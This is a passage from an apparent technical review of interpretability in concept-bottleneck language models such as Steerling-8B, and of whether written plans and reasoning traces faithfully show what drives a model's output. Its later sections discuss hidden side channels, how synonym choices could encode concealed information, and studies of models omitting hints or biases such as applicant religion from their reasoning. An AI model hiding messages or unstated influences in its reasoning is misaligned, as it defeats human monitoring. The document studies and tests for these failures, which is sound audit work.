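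During training, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop part of the residual, at a rate of 10 per cent in pretraining and 30 per cent later. This encourages hidden states that the concepts can reproduce on their own. But in normal use, nothing limits what information the residual can carry.

The same arithmetic can cancel a concept edit. If a user lowers an activation from 0.5 to 0 and the software then recalculates the residual, the new residual includes exactly what the user removed, and the output stays the same. The edit changes the output only if the residual keeps its old value.

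An earlier description of the design had no residual. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, wrote that only the known and discovered parts reached the output head, and that they had removed the direct path from the hidden state. That design would have restricted the output head to what the concepts could express. Two months later, Guide Labs announced the finished model in *Steerling-8B* (2026), which lists the residual as a third pathway.

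Even the earlier version had a side channel, because information could also bypass the labelled units through the discovered ones. The limit of 160 concepts per token doesn't restrict information much either. The choice of 32 concepts out of 33,732 can encode about 364 bits, before counting how strongly each one is active, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits.

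### What the 84 per cent counts

Guide Labs announced that over 84 per cent of the "token-level contribution" came from the concept module, and took this as a sign that the model does not do its real work in a side channel. Madsen and colleagues give the formula, which they average over predictions on held-out text:

concept contribution = (|known · W| + |discovered · W|) / (|known · W| + |discovered · W| + |residual · W|)

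The discovered concepts count in full. The invented scores below are for two tokens competing for the same position.

| Token | Known | Discovered | Residual | Score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "urgent" | 1.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 84% |
| "routine" | 1.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 93% |

The concept contribution for "urgent" is 84 per cent, but named concepts supply only 10 per cent. A second weakness is that the concept contribution is high for both "urgent" and "routine", even though the concepts don't affect which is more likely. They add 8.4 to each word's score, and a language model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the residual alone makes "urgent" about 2.7 times as likely as "routine".

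Large terms with opposite signs can also inflate the figure, as they do in Bhan and colleagues' gauge.

Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 85.1 per cent after pretraining, 87.6 after mid-training and 89.3 after instruction tuning. These figures, like the 84 per cent, combine known and discovered concepts, so named concepts could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the contribution.

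The training method gives some reason to expect a large discovered share, because the discovered units are trained to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts don't capture, and most of the labels are topics. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes discovered concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, and numbers written as words. Features like these are useful in text on any subject.

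Guide Labs has released the weights, so an auditor can measure the split by averaging the two terms separately. This is best done on the differences between the chosen token and its closest alternatives, with content words reported separately from commas and articles. The split also matters for Madsen and colleagues' conclusion that models like this become easier to understand as they grow. One of their four pieces of evidence is that concept contribution rises with computing power, but the rise could come from the discovered concepts alone.

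### What the labels describe

The labels come from a pipeline called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the same model named each cluster as a concept. Madsen and colleagues merged near-duplicate concepts, then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign the concepts to passages, and used it to label the whole training corpus. The "true labels" for the known concepts are therefore mostly the annotator's predictions. On passages the annotator had not seen, an automated judge gave its predictions an average relevance rating of 2.94 out of 5.

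In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, raters saw words typical of the passages assigned to a concept and scored how well different names fitted them. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by people averaged 3.50. In an earlier round, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in only 55 per cent of responses. The study tested the library, not what the trained model's units encode.

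The concept loss, which measures how well the trained units predict the annotator's labels, is 0.002 at every stage, but this is little evidence that they predict well. Almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model can get a low loss without reading the passage. The annotator assigned about eight concepts per passage in testing, and a model that gave every concept the same probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022.

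Guide Labs' AUC of 96.2 per cent for detecting known concepts is better evidence. But if the same AUC applied to ranking concepts within one passage, about 1,280 absent concepts would score higher than a typical present one.

Another measure, called known concept alignment, is based on a concept's effect on the output. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that the concept promotes most match its label. The average rating was 3.73 after pretraining and 3.81 after instruction tuning.

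The labels for the discovered concepts describe only this output side, because Guide Labs names the concepts after training by looking at the tokens they promote. A concept that promotes "colour" and "centre" gets a label about British spelling, but a reader can't learn from the label what in the input activates the concept, which could be a British address, a formal tone or the subject of cricket. Guide Labs also reports that the discovered concepts are less coherent by its own measure, scoring mostly between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the known concepts.

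### Removing the residual and the true labels

Madsen and colleagues tested their design choices on models with about a billion parameters. Training without the residual raised the concept contribution to 100 per cent by construction, but it harmed general ability enough that they kept the residual. In the finished 8-billion-parameter model, however, Guide Labs found that removing the residual had only a small effect on several standard benchmarks.

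These results can both be true. The two models differ greatly in size, and one was trained entirely without a residual, a restriction the finished model never had. Random dropping during training had also prepared the finished model to work with less of the residual. Many such benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a model can keep choosing the same answer even if the scores it assigns to the options change noticeably. An auditor can test whether the residual affects a particular kind of output by removing it and comparing the generated text directly.

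The other informative test concerned the labels that enter the sum during training. Madsen and colleagues start by replacing the model's predicted known activations with the annotator's labels at every step, an idea borrowed from independent training, and then reduce the share of steps that use these labels. In the smaller models, letting this share fall below half reduced concept alignment without improving ability. Benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the worse alignment.

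Madsen and colleagues therefore kept the share of true labels at half during pretraining. In mid-training they lowered it to zero, and concept alignment still rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77. True labels may matter most while the concepts are forming. But mid-training also changed the data, the penalties and the number of active concepts, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the labels.

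### Overlap that a linear penalty misses

If the discovered concepts duplicate the known ones, the model can express "medicine" without using the unit labelled "medicine". To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues penalise the covariance between the known part K and the discovered part D over N masked tokens:

penalty = ‖DᵀK‖² / (d²(N − 1))

Each column of K and D has its average subtracted, d is 4,096, and the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of the product. The penalty is zero when no coordinate of one part has a linear relationship with any coordinate of the other.

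This penalty can miss non-linear overlap, as can the linear adversary in Sun and colleagues' model. Suppose a known concept's activation is 0, 0.5 or 1 equally often, and a discovered concept's activation is 1 when the known concept's is 0 or 1, and 0 when it is 0.5. Their covariance is zero, yet they share about 0.92 bits of information.

Madsen and colleagues chose a linear penalty because the output head is linear, and they argue that linear independence is exactly what concept attribution requires. Linear independence keeps the contributions of the known and discovered concepts to a score from rising and falling together on average. The inspection claim requires the stronger condition that a reader who has seen the known concepts learns nothing more about the output from the discovered ones.

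The penalty also changes only the discovered units. If the unit labelled "sports" encodes something about gender as well, the penalty leaves that unit as it is.

Training did not bring the penalty to zero either. It was 1.907 after pretraining, 1.546 after mid-training and 2.863 after instruction tuning. These values have no natural scale, but the linear overlap nearly doubled in the last stage. The concept contribution improved in that stage, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the increase in overlap.

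### A fault in the label

Madsen and colleagues set five conditions for an interpretable model. Three of them make up causal faithfulness:

- The concepts must take part in computing the output.
- The stated contributions must predict what happens when someone edits a concept.
- The edits must be of a kind that the model encountered in training.

The other two requirements make up semantic faithfulness. Each label must accurately describe what its concept encodes, and the concepts together must account for a stated share of the prediction, with the residual also reported.

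On this view, leakage is a failure of the label rather than the arithmetic, as with the "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Madsen and colleagues also write that inherent interpretability is not "a global claim about every neuron or attention head", and that they do not claim people can understand the entire model.

This position is careful and narrower than the announcement's statement that the model "can explain every token it produces". The exact sum supports only causal faithfulness. A reader who relies on the concept names to inspect the model also needs semantic faithfulness, for which the evidence is much weaker. The condition about the stated share can also hide a problem, because a model can meet it mainly through discovered concepts, which are labeled only after training.

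### What happens before the last layer

The decomposition starts from the hidden state, after the transformer layers have run. The concept module holds about 4 per cent of the model's parameters. Suppose someone asks whether a dose is safe for a child, and the model answers "no". The decomposition might show that "medication safety" contributed most to that word, but not whether the earlier layers compared the dose with the child's weight, matched the question to a similar one from training or responded to a worried tone.

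The answer could even cause the activation. If "ambulance" is already determined at a middle layer, the final hidden state will encode that word, which may activate a unit for medical emergencies. The unit then adds to the score of "ambulance" and appears in the breakdown as a reason for it. The sum is exact whether the concept or the answer came first.

Ismail and colleagues describe a method called integrated gradients for tracing a concept's activation back to the prompt. It replaces a prompt token with a blank mask token, moves in small steps back to the real token, and adds up how the concept's activation responds along the way. This gives each prompt token a score. The scores can show that "toddler" helped activate "medication safety", but not what the layers in between computed.

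Within a block of 64 tokens, Steerling-8B first fills in the position it is most confident about, so a word near the end of a sentence can influence one near the beginning. An auditor therefore needs to know which tokens were already in place when the model calculated each decomposition.

### Steering through the concepts

If the named concepts drive the output, changing them should change the text. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly the concept appeared and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

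| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but reduced output quality. Even after mid-training, steering's combined score was slightly below prompting's score with the pretrained model. In the pretrained model, about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered, a problem they link to rarer concepts.

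Their method adds the concept's direction to the hidden state in every layer from a chosen point onwards, rather than editing the sum directly. The change passes through several more layers before it reaches the concept module, so the exact formula can't predict the result.

Madsen and colleagues attributed the weak response to the fact that pretraining had not included such changes. During mid-training, they therefore rewarded the model for activating a concept whenever they injected its direction, and for writing words typical of that concept. The later scores are good evidence that users can control the model, but poor evidence that the same concepts determine the text when nobody is steering, because the model was trained separately to respond to steering.

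### A clinical test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), an outside group, tried to use the concepts to correct medical mistakes. In *Interpretability without actionability*, they gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the rest were real messages with identifying details removed. Physicians agreed on the right answers, and a program searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call 911". The model recognised 51 of the 144 hazards and raised a false alarm in 78 of the 256 harmless cases.

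The steering results come from the physician-written cases, where the model had recognised 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between recognised and missed hazards in the other cases. They then set those concepts to a range of values.

| Change to the concepts | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Recognised hazards lost (of 47) |
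|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard-related concepts set to a high but normal value | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 | 29 |

Changing the hazard-related concepts did no better than changing random ones (p = 0.84), and both did more harm than good. Basu and colleagues conclude that the known concepts contribute almost nothing to the model's output. They note that 99.92 per cent of the activations were below 0.01, and suggest that the information reaches the output by other routes.

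This figure doesn't establish the conclusion, though the conclusion may be right. The model limits each token to 32 known concepts, so the sum excludes about 99.9 per cent of known concepts by design. A small activation can also make a large contribution if its direction is strong.

The results for random concepts raise a bigger doubt about the experiment. Setting random concepts to zero should change almost nothing, because the average activation was only 0.000126, yet the model lost 29 of its 47 correct answers. Basu and colleagues generated the baseline answers with random sampling, and mention deterministic generation only for two tests on another model. If every answer had been a fresh draw with the original 36 per cent chance of recognising a hazard, we would expect about 30 corrections and 30 losses, which is close to the 26 and 29 observed with random concepts. Most of the changes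 may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. Generating the answers again without editing any concepts would have measured that variation.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) use a placebo control for the same purpose in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, which also includes experiments on Steerling-8B. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice and, as the control, another copy on correct advice. Only the copy trained on harmful advice recommended urgent care significantly less often, so the fine-tuning process alone could not explain the drop.

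The clinical study is hard to generalise from for two other reasons. Even before steering, Steerling-8B's answers had a correlation of only 0.044 with the correct ones, and the version Guide Labs had announced was a base model without instruction tuning. Basu and colleagues found that another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, encoded the hazards internally without reflecting them in its answers, but they did not run that test on Steerling-8B. Steering Steerling-8B's concepts may have failed to correct its answers because the model had not encoded the hazards at all.

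The study also incorrectly describes the library as 33,732 medical concepts, and credits Sun and colleagues with training it. According to Madsen and colleagues, medicine accounts for only 8 per cent of the library, or about 2,700 concepts, while science accounts for 38 per cent. Most of the random concepts in the control were therefore probably unrelated to medicine.

The selected concepts had an average activation of 0.053 when the model recognised a hazard and 0.051 when it missed one. This is the most useful result for someone reading the concept layer, and it doesn't depend on steering. Averaging over many concepts and kinds of hazard can hide differences in individual cases, but these averages give no evidence that monitoring the concepts would have shown which hazards the model would miss.

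Basu and colleagues also added racial or ethnic descriptions to the physician-written cases. Accuracy did not change by a statistically significant amount, but the activations of hundreds of known concepts did. The library has only 38 labels for demographic references. Some of the other affected concepts may concern related subjects, such as migration or inherited disease. Any unrelated ones are good candidates for a leakage test, because their labels don't suggest that they would respond to a patient's race.

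## Testing what a written plan leaves out

When a plan is written in ordinary words, people can read the same plan that the generator receives, so nobody has to label units with names that may not fit. But the generator may also receive information that is not in the plan, and the plan's wording may affect the output in ways unrelated to its meaning. How the system connects the plan to the text determines which of these can happen.

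### Three ways to connect a plan to the text

Most systems give the generator both the prompt and the plan, as in the general formula from Wyatt and colleagues. That formula doesn't require the text to depend on the plan, because p(text | plan, prompt) could equal p(text | prompt) for every possible plan. Ordinary training doesn't require it either, since the generator can use either the prompt or the plan to predict the text when the same detail appears in both. The side channel and leakage through wording therefore both remain possible.

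Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, apply the same formula to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a question. They call the reasoning faithful if

p(answer | prompt, reasoning) = p(answer | reasoning),

which means that I(answer; prompt | reasoning) = 0. This condition rules out a side channel that adds information. It doesn't rule out leakage, because "reasoning" here means the exact words, not their plain meaning. Wang and colleagues also explain why developers rarely impose the condition from the start. Many different chains of reasoning are valid for the same question, and a model that has to answer from its reasoning alone may learn to write reasoning that just gives the answer away.

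A plan-only system removes the prompt before the generator starts, so the text comes from p(text | plan). This closes the direct path, but the plan's wording can still leak information about the prompt. How the developers remove the prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues stop the answer from drawing directly on the question, but they let it use the hidden states that the model computed for the reasoning while the question was still visible. As they acknowledge, those states can contain information from the question that is not in the words of the reasoning. They report better accuracy with this method than with deleting the question, as one would expect if the hidden states still held something useful. A system is plan-only in the strict sense only if the generator reads the plan afresh, as text, and receives nothing else from the planning stage.

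The third option is to write the plan in a restricted symbolic language and give the generator only that plan. If the language has just one way to express each fact, synonyms can't carry extra information. Any choice the language still allows, such as the order of the facts, can.

### A plan that a program can check

*Step-by-Step* (Moryossef, Goldberg and Dagan, 2019) describes a system of this kind that turns lists of facts into short texts. Given that John's birthplace is London and his employer is IBM, it might produce "John, who was born in London, works for IBM." The planner outputs bracketed trees of names and relations, which specify which facts share a sentence, which comes first, and whether to write that John works for IBM or that IBM employs John. A translation network then turns each tree into a sentence without access to the original list.

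Because the plan uses the same symbols as the input, a program can confirm that every fact appears in it exactly once. *Improving Quality and Efficiency in Plan-based Neural Data-to-Text Generation* (Moryossef, Dagan and Goldberg, 2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, added a check on the finished text that compares the order of the names in each sentence with their order in the plan. Out of 440 facts, a network that worked directly from the list omitted 41 and repeated or invented 29. These figures fell to 6 and 3 with the symbolic plan, and to zero with the additional check. Even then, 14 facts were wrong, because the check covers the names but not the relations between them. It would accept "Apollo 8 was a crew member on William Anders", a sentence that the first version produced.

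A plan that repeats the whole input leaves nothing out, but such a plan works only when the task is to express every fact on a list. A plan for an essay or a reply to a patient has to leave out most of what could matter, and nobody can list all of it in advance.

Even a symbolic plan can carry extra information in how it arranges its facts. Two facts can be arranged in 12 ways (3.6 bits). One of Moryossef and colleagues' examples with four facts has 1,295 possible plans (10.3 bits), and one with five facts has 9,460 (13.2 bits). In their original system, a fixed scoring rule picks the arrangement using only the types of relation and the number of facts. Both are already visible in the plan, so the arrangement adds no information. A planner with access to information not written in the plan could encode some of it in the arrangement.

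### How much information fits into the wording

Ordinary language leaves far more room. Suppose a plan contains 40 words that each have three equally good synonyms, counting the original word as one of the three. The planner can then write the same plan in 3⁴⁰ ways, or about 12 billion billion. Choosing among them gives

40 × log₂ 3 ≈ 63 bits

of free choice, none of which changes the plan's meaning. The answer to a multiple-choice question with four options takes only two bits, so the choice of two words would be enough to encode it.

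The 63 bits are a capacity, and most plans will use little or none of it to carry information about the prompt. If the planner picks its synonyms at random, they carry none. Information leaks only if the planner's word choice depends on something in the prompt and the generator's output depends on that word choice. This can happen by accident, for example if a planner writes "kids" when the prompt is informal and "children" when it is formal, and the generator has learned to write more casually after "kids". A model could also learn to hide messages in its wording deliberately.

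### Four tests on one example

An auditor can test for the prompt path and the wording path by changing one thing at a time. In an invented example, a system that recommends walks receives prompt A: "My friend is 78 and we are visiting the lake on Saturday. Which walk should we do?" The planner writes plan A: "Suggest bringing water. Mention the café. Recommend the lakeside path." Prompt B is about a running club instead of a friend, and plan B is "Suggest an early start. Mention the view. Recommend the ridge path."

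The exact words of the text will differ from run to run, so the auditor chooses two properties to count: whether the text recommends the lakeside path, and whether it points out places to rest, which neither plan mentions. If the text depends only on the meaning of the plan, the four tests should come out as follows:

- **Swap the plans.** With prompt A and plan B, the texts should look like those that plan B produces with its own prompt.
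- **Hold the plan and change the prompt.** With plan A and a friend aged 28 instead of 78, nothing should change.
- **Paraphrase the plan.** When a separate model rewords plan A and a person confirms that the meaning is the same, nothing should change.
- **Truncate the plan.** Without the last sentence of plan A, the generator should have to guess the path.

The auditor generates 100 texts in each condition:

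| Condition | Lakeside path | Places to rest |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, plan A | 100 | 80 |
| Prompt B, plan B | 0 | 4 |
| Swap: prompt A, plan B | 3 | 76 |
| Hold plan A, change the age to 28 | 100 | 20 |
| Paraphrase plan A | 100 | 78 |
| Truncate plan A | 91 | 81 |

The swap shows that the recommended path follows the plan when the plan and the prompt disagree. The places to rest do not, because they appear about as often with plan B as with plan A. With the plan held fixed, the generator points out places to rest in 80 texts for the older friend and 20 for the younger one, so this difference comes from the age in the prompt. If the two ages are equally likely, whether a text includes places to rest has one bit of entropy, and knowing the age reduces that to 0.72 bits. The prompt therefore contributes 0.28 bits about this property that a reader of the plan can't see.

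The paraphrase changed almost nothing. When the true rate is 80 per cent, two batches of 100 texts generated under identical conditions typically differ by about six, so a difference of two is no evidence of leakage. An auditor should compare two such batches before running any of the tests.

The generator nearly always recommends the lakeside path even when the plan is truncated and no longer names it, so it can work out the right path from the prompt. But the swap test shows that it follows the plan when the plan and the prompt conflict. In normal use the two agree, and neither test can show which of them determined the path.

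If the generator in this system saw only the plan, the friend's age could affect the text only through the plan, so the swap and fixed-plan tests would mainly check that the prompt had been removed. Suppose the planner writes "advise" for older people and "suggest" for younger ones, and the generator has learned to add places to rest after "advise". Holding the plan fixed would miss this because the word would stay the same. The paraphrase test would find it if the rewording replaced that word. The auditor would still have to show that the planner's choice of word depends on the age, for example by having the planner write 100 plans for each version of the prompt and counting how often each word appears.

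### Models that follow reasoning they do not need

Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's answer changed on 500 easy science questions. The researchers tested the original model, a version they trained to rely more on its reasoning, a version that could not draw directly on the question when answering, and a version with both changes.

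| What the researchers changed | Original | Training only | Blocking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced the reasoning with reasoning towards a different answer | 96.2% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Kept the reasoning and replaced the question | 35.8% | 23.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Replaced the reasoning with dots | 4.2% | 7.8% | 61.0% | 63.6% |

The original model behaved like the generator in the walking example. When given reasoning that led to a different answer, it adopted that answer 96 per cent of the time, but when dots replaced the reasoning, it changed its answer only 4 per cent of the time. The swap alone would have suggested that the model relied almost completely on the text. Truncating the reasoning gave a similar result to the dots, with the model keeping its answer about 97 per cent of the time, averaged over the cutoff points.

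Blocking the direct route changed these results far more than training did. But a model guessing among four options should have changed its answer about 75 per cent of the time with dots, not 61 or 64. The difference may come from the answer options, which stayed visible and can give clues, or from hidden states the model computed while it could still see the question.

On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, the test with fixed reasoning gave the opposite result. The answer changed for 38.2 per cent of replaced questions with the original Llama model and 48.0 per cent with the full method. Wang and colleagues had to keep the statement visible, because without it the model would have had nothing to judge. The same reasoning can also correctly lead to "true" for one statement and "false" for its opposite. An auditor should therefore change only the parts of a prompt that should not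 affect the answer once the plan is known, and keep the task itself the same.

All of these figures concern multiple-choice and true-or-false answers. A reasoning trace usually leads up to its answer, whereas a plan for a text leaves most of the details to the generator. The same tests can be used on text plans, but these percentages don't apply to them. A generator that can see the prompt is also more likely to draw on it when writing a whole page than when giving a short answer.

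### Parts of a plan that never reach the generator

Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, studied models that write a plan before they draw a picture. They kept the image generator and its random seeds fixed and replaced the plan with other text. In one of their three systems, the language model Qwen3-8B writes the plan and the image generator SDXL draws from it. SDXL's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, but 93 per cent of the plans exceeded that limit and half were longer than 117 tokens.

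When Xu and colleagues cut the plans to fit the system's window, 272 of 286 pictures were byte-for-byte identical to those made from the full plans. They also moved the sentence giving an object's colour to the end of the plan, after 71 words of padding. The share of pictures with the right colour fell from 67 to 20 per cent, about the same as when the plan didn't mention colour. The same change did not lower the share in BAGEL, a system with a longer window.

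This is the reverse of leakage, since the reader sees instructions that could not have affected the result. The inspection equation doesn't detect it, because extra words in M never make the output harder to predict. Text generators usually have windows much longer than 77 tokens, so a cut-off like this is less likely with a text plan, but a careless length setting could cause one. An easy test is to shorten the plan, keep the same random seed, and compare the outputs.

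In the same study, Xu and colleagues also tested the effect of paraphrasing plans for pictures. They reworded plans for 20 scenes without changing their meaning and had each model draw each scene three times. In T2I-R1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason before drawing, the share of pictures with the right colour fell by 37 percentage points and the share with the right number of objects by 25. In BAGEL the falls were 10 and 2 points, which could be chance with 60 pictures per condition. T2I-R1 is therefore clearly sensitive to wording, but leakage also requires the planner's choice of words to depend on the prompt, which the study did not test.

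Xu and colleagues compared prompts that BAGEL handled well without a plan with prompts on which it failed. On a quality scale from 0 to 2, adding the model's own plan raised scores by 0.61 on the failed prompts and made no measurable difference on the others (−0.07 ± 0.07). Padding of the same length added almost nothing on the failed prompts. An auditor who tests only easy prompts could conclude that a plan doesn't affect quality when the generator relies on it for hard prompts.

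### Training a model to answer from its reasoning alone

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) withheld the question when the model predicted the answer. The model first reads the question and writes reasoning of limited length, such as 100 tokens for a school maths problem. The same model then predicts the answer from that reasoning, which it reads as fresh text. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable than the untrained model's reasoning does. For comparison, they trained a second version in the same way but kept the question in the input for the prediction.

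| Task | Before training | Reasoning only | Question also visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simple word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

On four of the five tasks, the reasoning contained nearly everything the model needed. On the fifth, the exam questions, performance fell by 13 percentage points.

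Viteri and colleagues then damaged the reasoning by deleting parts of it or replacing characters. On the science questions, the reasoning-only model lost 25 points more accuracy than the version that could also see the question, averaged over the types and amounts of damage. Some difference is inevitable, because the reasoning-only model has no other source of information. More surprisingly, replacing a fifth of the characters on the addition task destroyed about half of the correct answers in both versions, even though one of them could still see the numbers to be added. A model that can see the prompt therefore doesn't necessarily use it.

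One of their experiments uses notes that resemble a plan for a text. The model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens of notes, and predicts the next 100 tokens of the article from the notes alone. Deleting all the notes lowered the log-probability of the real continuation by 1.26 nats (1.8 bits) more in this version than in one where the model still had the article in its context. If that figure covers all 100 tokens, as the printed formula implies, the difference is small, which would mean that the notes contained little that helped predict the wording of the continuation, or that the version with the article also relied on its notes to some extent.

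A plan-only system can still leak information through its wording. Viteri and colleagues argue that their model is unlikely to develop a private code, because training penalises it for departing from the original model's way of writing. They also found that reasoning written by Llama helped other models predict the answers, including the much smaller GPT-2. This is good evidence that a useful part of the information is in ordinary language, but not that all of it is, since other models could benefit from the plain meaning while Llama also uses something extra. The separately trained bird classifiers could use each other's hidden concept codes, which is another reason for caution. Paraphrasing the same reasoning would be a more direct test. Randomly corrupting characters can't replace it, because that destroys the meaning along with the wording.

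Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that the training makes the reasoning enough to predict the answer, but still doesn't make it an account of how the model found the answer. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that contains it. Someone who reads the justification could predict the answer perfectly and still be wrong about where it came from.

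### Influences that the reasoning omits

A plan can also omit something that shaped it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested this on the reasoning traces of 12 open-weight reasoning models by adding hints to 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included answers suggested by the user and clues in the metadata. In the 10,276 cases where the hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it 69.7 per cent of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on model family and training method than on size.

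The average is uncertain, because a different automatic classifier put it at 82.6 per cent on the same cases. Deciding whether a model has acknowledged an influence takes judgement, since a trace can mention a hint only to dismiss it. In a simpler keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. So if a system shows readers a summary of its plan instead of the plan that the generator received, a test of one may not apply to the other.

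Young chose his hints in advance, whereas Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for omitted influences automatically. In their method, a language model proposes details that might affect a decision. Each detail is added to an application or removed from it, and a statistical test checks whether decisions shift in one direction. The method reports a detail if the shift is significant and the model being tested cites the detail as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. They applied the method to seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions.

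In one case, a sentence about the applicant's religion affected loan decisions by Claude Sonnet 4. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Some of those decisions probably flipped by chance, so that figure may exaggerate how often the model failed to mention a real influence. The shift in approvals is still solid evidence that religion mattered.

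In the published example, the applicant's religion influenced the decision through how the model weighed the debt-to-income ratio. Debts and income were the same in both versions, but the model called the ratio too great a concern in the rejection and said good credit outweighed it in the approval. Each decision followed from the reasoning above it, so someone who read the reasoning could have predicted the decision without knowing the applicant's religion.

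Such a case could pass all four plan tests. If the reasoning is held fixed, changing the religion in the prompt might not change the answer, because the religion has already influenced the reasoning. I(answer; prompt | reasoning) could be zero. The equation guarantees that a reader can predict the output from the plan, but the plan may still omit the reasons for its own content. Similarly, the walking system may recommend the lakeside path because the friend is 78, but its plan contains only the recommendation. To find this kind of influence, an auditor has to change one detail of the prompt, let the planner write a new plan, and compare the two plans and the two texts.

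Both studies used reasoning traces and did not measure omissions in text plans. Omissions are probably at least as common in plans, because a plan of a few sentences has less room to mention influences than a long trace does.

### Answers that form before the text reveals them

The model may also have settled on an output before it writes the words that seem to lead to it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. At many points in each reasoning trace, they tried to determine the final answer by applying a probe to the model's internal activations, prompting the model to answer immediately, and having a separate language model judge whether the reasoning model had committed to an answer in the text so far.

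On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science problems. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard problems its activations revealed the answer somewhat earlier than its text did.

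Stopping the reasoning early, once the probe was confident, lost little accuracy and saved up to 80 per cent of the tokens on the recall questions and 30 per cent on the science problems. This truncation test suggests that much of the text on easy questions did not affect the answer.

The researchers encouraged the reading model to reply that the text was not yet sufficient when that was the case, to keep it from solving the question itself. Part of the gap therefore comes from the reading model withholding an answer, since a text can suggest an answer before stating it definitively. The type of probe also mattered, as linear probes on single tokens performed near chance and only probes that combined information from many tokens recovered the answer.

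Evidence about ordinary prose is thinner. Wyatt and colleagues describe an experiment in which linear probes on GPT-J-6B's middle layers could predict two or three tokens ahead, and they take this as proof that language models plan several steps in advance. But a few tokens are much less than the content of a paragraph, and some phrases are so predictable that a probe could complete them even if the model had no plan.

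When a model writes a text plan, it may have already determined more of its output than the plan records. If the same model then writes the output, its hidden states can carry the unrecorded part forward unless the system discards them. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* prevents this by using separate models for planning and writing, so only text passes between them. But a writing model that also sees the prompt can still add content that isn't in the plan.

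## Training methods that reduce leakage, and their costs

Ordinary training doesn't penalise unlabelled information in a concept layer. Researchers have tried to keep it out by passing on less of each unit's score, by giving the missing information another route, and by adding a penalty. These methods can lower accuracy, but a drop is expected if the model was relying on unlabelled information to answer correctly. When a method is reported to reduce leakage without lowering accuracy, it is worth checking whether the leakage that helped the model answer is still there.

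### Early remedies that pass on less

The simplest remedy is to use hard (yes-or-no) concepts. The hard model in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* samples 200 sets of them from the predicted probabilities, runs the output predictor on each set, and averages the results.

Averaging lets some of the decimals back in. Suppose a concept has probability p, and the output predictor gives "dog" a probability of a when the concept is present and b when it is absent. The average is

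p × a + (1 − p) × b

If p is 0.91 for cats and 0.94 for dogs, the two results differ by at most 0.03, whereas an output predictor trained on soft scores could turn the same difference into a confident answer. But a reader who sees only "fur: present" still doesn't see the value of p, which affected the result.

On the bird photographs, where the concept list is complete, the hard model identified 79.5 per cent of species correctly, compared with 82.7 per cent for the best soft model. The loss of accuracy is much larger when the list lacks what the task needs. Almudévar and colleagues used robot-arm images (MPI3D) in which the listed concepts reveal little about an object's shape. A standard model was 99.9 per cent accurate on these images and a hard model was 24.2 per cent accurate, so most of the standard model's accuracy came from leakage.

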